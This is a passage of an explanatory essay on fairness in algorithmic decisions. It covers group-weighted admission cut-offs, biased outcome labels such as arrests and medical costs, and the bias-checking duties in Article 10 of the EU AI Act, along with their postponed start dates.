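They consider a planner who can admit a limited number of people to a programme and gives extra weight to benefits for a disadvantaged group. The planner does best with this procedure:

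1. Use all the data, including group membership, to estimate each person's outcome as accurately as possible.
2. Multiply each estimate by the weight on that person's group.
3. Admit people in order of the result until the places run out.

If the weight is 1.25 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, the disadvantaged group's cut-off is 40% when everyone else's is 50%. Because the number of places is fixed, the planner admits more people from the disadvantaged group and fewer from the other, but still chooses the most promising people within each. Training with a fairness constraint may discard information needed to identify those people. Cruz and Hardt found that separate cut-offs matched or beat constrained training, which is consistent with this argument.

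Chohlas-Wood and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a hypothetical city that can pay for only some defendants' rides to court. Black residents live further away on average, so their rides cost more. In a simulation, the most efficient plan got 730 extra people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides reduced the total to 710. When the researchers put a choice of this kind to 144 Americans, only 19% preferred the most efficient plan. Better predictions could not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

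### When nobody knows how the label is biased

Rambachan and colleagues say their result holds even when the label is biased against one group. With plenty of data, their planner predicts the label accurately, then converts the prediction into an estimate of the target using beliefs about how the label relates to the target. The planner ignores the data only if the label seems to carry no information about the target. But the planner cannot check those beliefs by collecting more records of the label.

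In the earlier policing example, the corrected estimates depend on the arrest rates the planner assumes. Two people have the same number of past arrests, and an accurate model predicts 2.5 future arrests for the one in a heavily policed area and 1.75 for the other. If the planner knows that 50% of offences lead to arrest in the first area and 25% in the second, dividing the predicted arrests by these rates gives the correct estimates of 5 and 7 future offences. If the planner instead believes the rates are 40% and 35%, the estimates are about 6.3 and 5, and the person in the heavily policed area wrongly appears more likely to offend.

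This also resolves an apparent conflict with the rubric study. Rambachan and colleagues' planner never discards an input, because it has sound beliefs and can use the extra information while correcting for the bias. Someone who treats the label as the target cannot correct for the bias, and may get better predictions by leaving inputs out.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group only partly makes up for mistaken beliefs about how the label is biased, because it doesn't change how people are ranked within each group. Suppose medical costs understate illness most for the poorest Black patients. A lower cut-off would admit more Black patients to a care programme, but could still rank the sickest of them below other Black patients who are better able to get appointments. A planner who is unsure how the label is biased can at least check whether the decision would change under other plausible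 assumptions.

Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. In their model, if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the best regulation lets firms use any input that predicts the outcome. This assumes that the regulator and the firms care about the same outcome. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which outcome matters, and cite the health-care cost score as an example.

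People who act on a prediction can also correct an algorithm's bias or undo a fix. Grote and Keeling argue that patients have grounds to complain of unfairness only if the final decision is unfair, so a doctor who corrects for a biased algorithm can still treat them fairly. But they also cite an experiment in which people who saw algorithmic risk scores tended to adjust them upwards for Black defendants and downwards for white ones.

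### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires some organisations to look for bias in their data. It applies to providers of high-risk AI systems that they develop by training models on data. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and admission to education. These providers must:

- set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure
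- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination
- take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases
- identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, and work out how to deal with them.

The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative. The Act allows providers to process sensitive information such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This can help with audits that compare groups.

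The Act's requirement to state assumptions is the most relevant to label bias, because a provider that uses performance reviews to measure ability has to say so. But the Act gives no method for finding a bias that does not show up in the records, and a provider could examine its data carefully and still miss one.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
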